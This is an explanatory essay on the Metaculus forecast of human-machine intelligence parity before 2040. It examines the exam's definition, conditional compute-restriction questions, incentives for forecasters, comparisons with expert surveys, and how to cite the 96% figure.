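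Carlsmith spent little time on dates and offered only "a few quick data points". He put the parity figure in the same bullet point as a Metaculus date for AGI, between a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and a survey of AI experts. He didn't calculate his 65% for the first premise from these, and said his views came partly from Open Philanthropy's own investigations. If a higher parity forecast had persuaded him to raise that premise to 80% and he had left the others unchanged, his overall estimate of the risk would have gone from about 5% to about 6%.

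His wording is a bigger problem than the weight he gave the number. He wrote "human-machine intelligent parity by 2040" and linked to the definition instead of stating it. Anyone who doesn't follow the link will probably picture machines that match people at everything. But a machine could pass the parity exam without being able to carry out a long plan or understand what power is for.

Most other uses of the forecast are on forecasting sites. Tamay's question 1394 uses a jump in the forecast as a sign of surprising progress. In 2024, Anthony's page linked to two questions conditional on parity, one about when a country of a million people will adopt a universal basic income and the other about limits on computing power.

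### Parity and limits on computing power

Metaculus' *Human/Machine Intelligence Parity by 2040?* asks how likely the United States is to restrict computing capacity before 2050. The 52 forecasters gave 30% if parity arrives by 2040 and 15% if it doesn't. Metaculus doesn't label the two answers, but the first one listed, 30%, must be the "if yes" answer. When the condition in a similar question, *US restricts compute before 2026?*, turned out false, Metaculus annulled the first answer.

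With parity at 96%, the two answers imply an overall chance of restrictions of 0.96 × 30% + 0.04 × 15%, or 29.4%. Forecasters gave 41.9% in December 2024 and 39.9% in June 2026 on the same question without a condition, Metaculus' *Will the United States place restrictions on compute capacity before 2050?* (2022). No probability of parity can reconcile these numbers, because a weighted average of 30% and 15% can't exceed 30%. Different people probably answered the conditional and unconditional questions. The unconditional one had 101 forecasters in 2024, and their forecasts varied widely.

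The figures also don't show that parity itself would double the chance of restrictions. Rapid progress in AI could make both more likely, and early restrictions could prevent parity. The same figures imply that news of US restrictions should raise the odds of parity from 24:1 to 48:1, or from 96% to 98%, but this doesn't mean that restricting computing power would help machines reach parity.

The 15% deserves less trust than the 30%. If the parity forecast is right, Metaculus will almost certainly annul the "if no" answer, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about it.

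Conditional forecasts can still be useful. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability doesn't tell them whether their own decisions would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast would differ under different policies, as the compute question with the 2026 deadline does. Its 12 forecasters expected AI capable of developing AI software in July 2028 with restrictions and in April 2027 without them, a delay of 15 months. The parity version is less useful to a policymaker because it is conditional on parity rather than on a policy, and no government can decide whether parity happens.

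### An exam is not a job

Critics of Metaculus' two AGI date questions complain that the tasks are short. A machine could complete them all and still be unable to replace an office worker, because it loses track of work that takes weeks. The complaint applies at least as strongly to the parity question, which has a single two-hour task.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is widely used, and both from its effects on society. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades later. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But anyone who argues from the 96% to mass unemployment by 2040 has to defend separately the claims that AI will be widely used by then and that its use will put many people out of work.

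This is a fault in the argument rather than the question. It makes sense for the question to use a short exam, because an exam produces a result the same day, while people could argue for years over whether machines can do most jobs.

Other criticisms of the AGI questions apply only partly to the parity question. The easier AGI question limits how many SAT exams a system's training data may contain, a number developers may never disclose, but the parity exam has no such limit. Critics also point out that a chatbot reveals itself in a Turing test when it refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon. In the parity exam, a system that refused would lose marks instead. For example, a panel could ask for working code to break into a computer program, which a computer science student might write and a commercial model might refuse to write. The developer could avoid this problem by entering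 a less restricted version.

### Which question are forecasters answering?

Forecasters may be answering their own idea of AGI instead of the written rules. This objection also began with the AGI date questions, and it may be more serious for the parity question, whose title suggests much more than its exam tests. Tamay, who based a question on this one, called parity forecasts "predictions of AGI" in the title of question 1394. That question's description, which Manifold copied, says the exam compares machines with "human experts" in the three subjects, although the rules specify graduate students. A casual visitor could certainly make the same mistake.

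Misreading the question could push the forecast either way. People who imagine a harder test than the real one will give a probability that is too low, while those who forget that somebody has to hold the test may give one that is too high. The crowd rates parity as more likely than the outcome in the harder AGI question, which is mildly reassuring, but the titles alone could explain that difference.

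### Who forecasts, and for what reward

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so it is wrong to write that "experts" put parity at 96%. Sarma and colleagues add that technologists with a particular outlook may be overrepresented among the forecasters. Both points apply to every AI question on the site.

Still, experts have made some very bad forecasts about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Expertise helped somewhat, since Todd found that AI experts had underestimated recent progress less than the general public and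 superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) did.

The objection about rewards is harder to answer. In a prediction market, a bet on 2040 ties up the bettor's money until then. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they don't have that problem, but they may have to wait until 2040 for their score. One of the site's scores counts only the forecasts standing at a set moment. For Anthony's question, that moment was 3 December 2016, two days after the question opened, so nobody forecasting today can earn anything from that score.

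The scoring also does little to reward precision near 100%. A logarithmic score, for example, gives a forecaster 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they put on what happened. If the true chance of parity is 98%, raising a forecast from 96% to 98% gains 0.6 points on average, while raising it from 50% to 98% gains about 60. A forecaster who cares about points therefore has a reason to get the rough level right, but almost no reason to work out whether it should be 96% or 98%.

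Larger rewards may not make forecasts much more accurate. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasts in a tournament with prize money were less accurate than the site's average, though the tournament's questions may have been harder.

### Why other forecasts are so much lower

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019 and reanalysed a similar survey from 2016. The researchers' combined forecasts put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 22% in 2016 and 18% in 2019. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050. Each group was forecasting something much harder than the parity exam.

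| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthony, November 2025 | A machine outscores two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam | 96% before 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2016 survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 22% by 2040 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 survey | Machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them | 18% by 2040 |
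| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, under a strict definition | Median year 2050 |

The institute's definition requires, among other things, a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The panel must then agree that such a system exists, which could happen years after it appears. The 2050 date also assumes the panel agrees before 2100.

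A machine that could do nearly all paid work better than people would presumably also beat graduate students in an exam. So a person who gives such a machine an 18% chance should give a machine winning the exam at least 18%, apart from any doubt about whether someone will hold the exam. They can consistently give the exam win 96%, because winning the exam is easier.

Wording can shift an answer by decades even when the same people reply. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Zhang and colleagues found that people gave earlier dates when asked when the chance would reach 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year. The parity question takes the second form, which tends to produce more cautious answers, so its form doesn't explain why the 96% forecast is so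 high.

Time explains part of the gap, because the 18% predates GPT-3 and the 96% is from 2025. The two forecasts closest in time are the 18% from 2019 and the 54% parity forecast from April 2021. The difference between them is smaller, but the odds still differ about fivefold.

A forecast also depends on who is asked. Epoch AI describes a 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, whose 421 respondents used practically the same definition as the 2016 researchers. Half of them expected machines to meet it by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The 2016 researchers had given even odds only by 2058. A high number can therefore come from a crowd that expects rapid progress rather than from an easy test, and Metaculus may well have such a crowd.

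### How forecasts of AI have turned out

Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. He checked for bias by looking at where the true values fell within the crowd's forecasts. If a crowd is unbiased, about a tenth of the results should fall below its 10th percentile, half below its median, and so on. He found no evidence of bias across all the questions together.

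However, the crowd underestimated AI's benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also only narrowly beat chance, with an average log score of 0.701, where spreading probability evenly over all possible answers scores zero. The site's average on numerical questions was 2.17.

These results are now mostly of historical interest because Prieto scored the aggregate that Metaculus has since retired, and most of the questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Accuracy was no worse on questions about two years ahead than on those less than a year ahead, which is encouraging but only weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 will be accurate.

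The AI Digest's respondents predicted 2025 benchmark scores well. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was somewhat too high for a software engineering test and far too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%. They were worse at predicting other outcomes. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

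Todd found that forecasters had mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists predicted lower scores. AI had passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. But he and most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

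On FrontierMath, a group of AI enthusiasts did better than a panel that included superforecasters. This only slightly weakens the case for dismissing Metaculus on the grounds that its users are enthusiasts, because any group that expects rapid progress will look accurate when progress is rapid. Within the AI Digest's group, the people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the others.

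The parity exam is more like a benchmark than an economic forecast, so these errors suggest that the crowd may be underestimating how well machines will be able to do on it. They are much weaker evidence on practical doubts, such as whether anyone will hold the exam and how hard the panel will try to make the machine fail. Those doubts could easily account for most of the remaining 4%.

### Citing the number

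In February 2025, Aguirre told the podcast host Daniel Filan that Metaculus had been "surprisingly little" use to the Future of Life Institute, which he now runs. Once people have defined a question carefully, he said, a decision hardly ever depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%. He had found it far more useful to work out what he needed to know and turn that into questions with clear answers.

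He made exceptions for large differences. Some people left Ukraine because Metaculus gave a higher chance of war than most others did. He also thought it mattered to AI safety work whether the site's AGI date was 2030 or 2035, or whether the chance of human-level AGI by some date was 30% or 70%. By that standard, the parity forecast's rise from 54% to 96% could matter to someone's plans, but its dip from 97.5% to 96% almost certainly doesn't.

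A citation should therefore put the exam first and the exact percentage second. It also needs a date, because the forecast changes, and a writer should check for a newer value before using this one:

> On 21 November 2025, the Metaculus community prediction was 96% for question 384, "Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" About 2,800 people had forecast on it. The question resolves yes if, before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students (one each in physics, mathematics and computer science) on a two-hour exam that expert interviewers design to favour the students.
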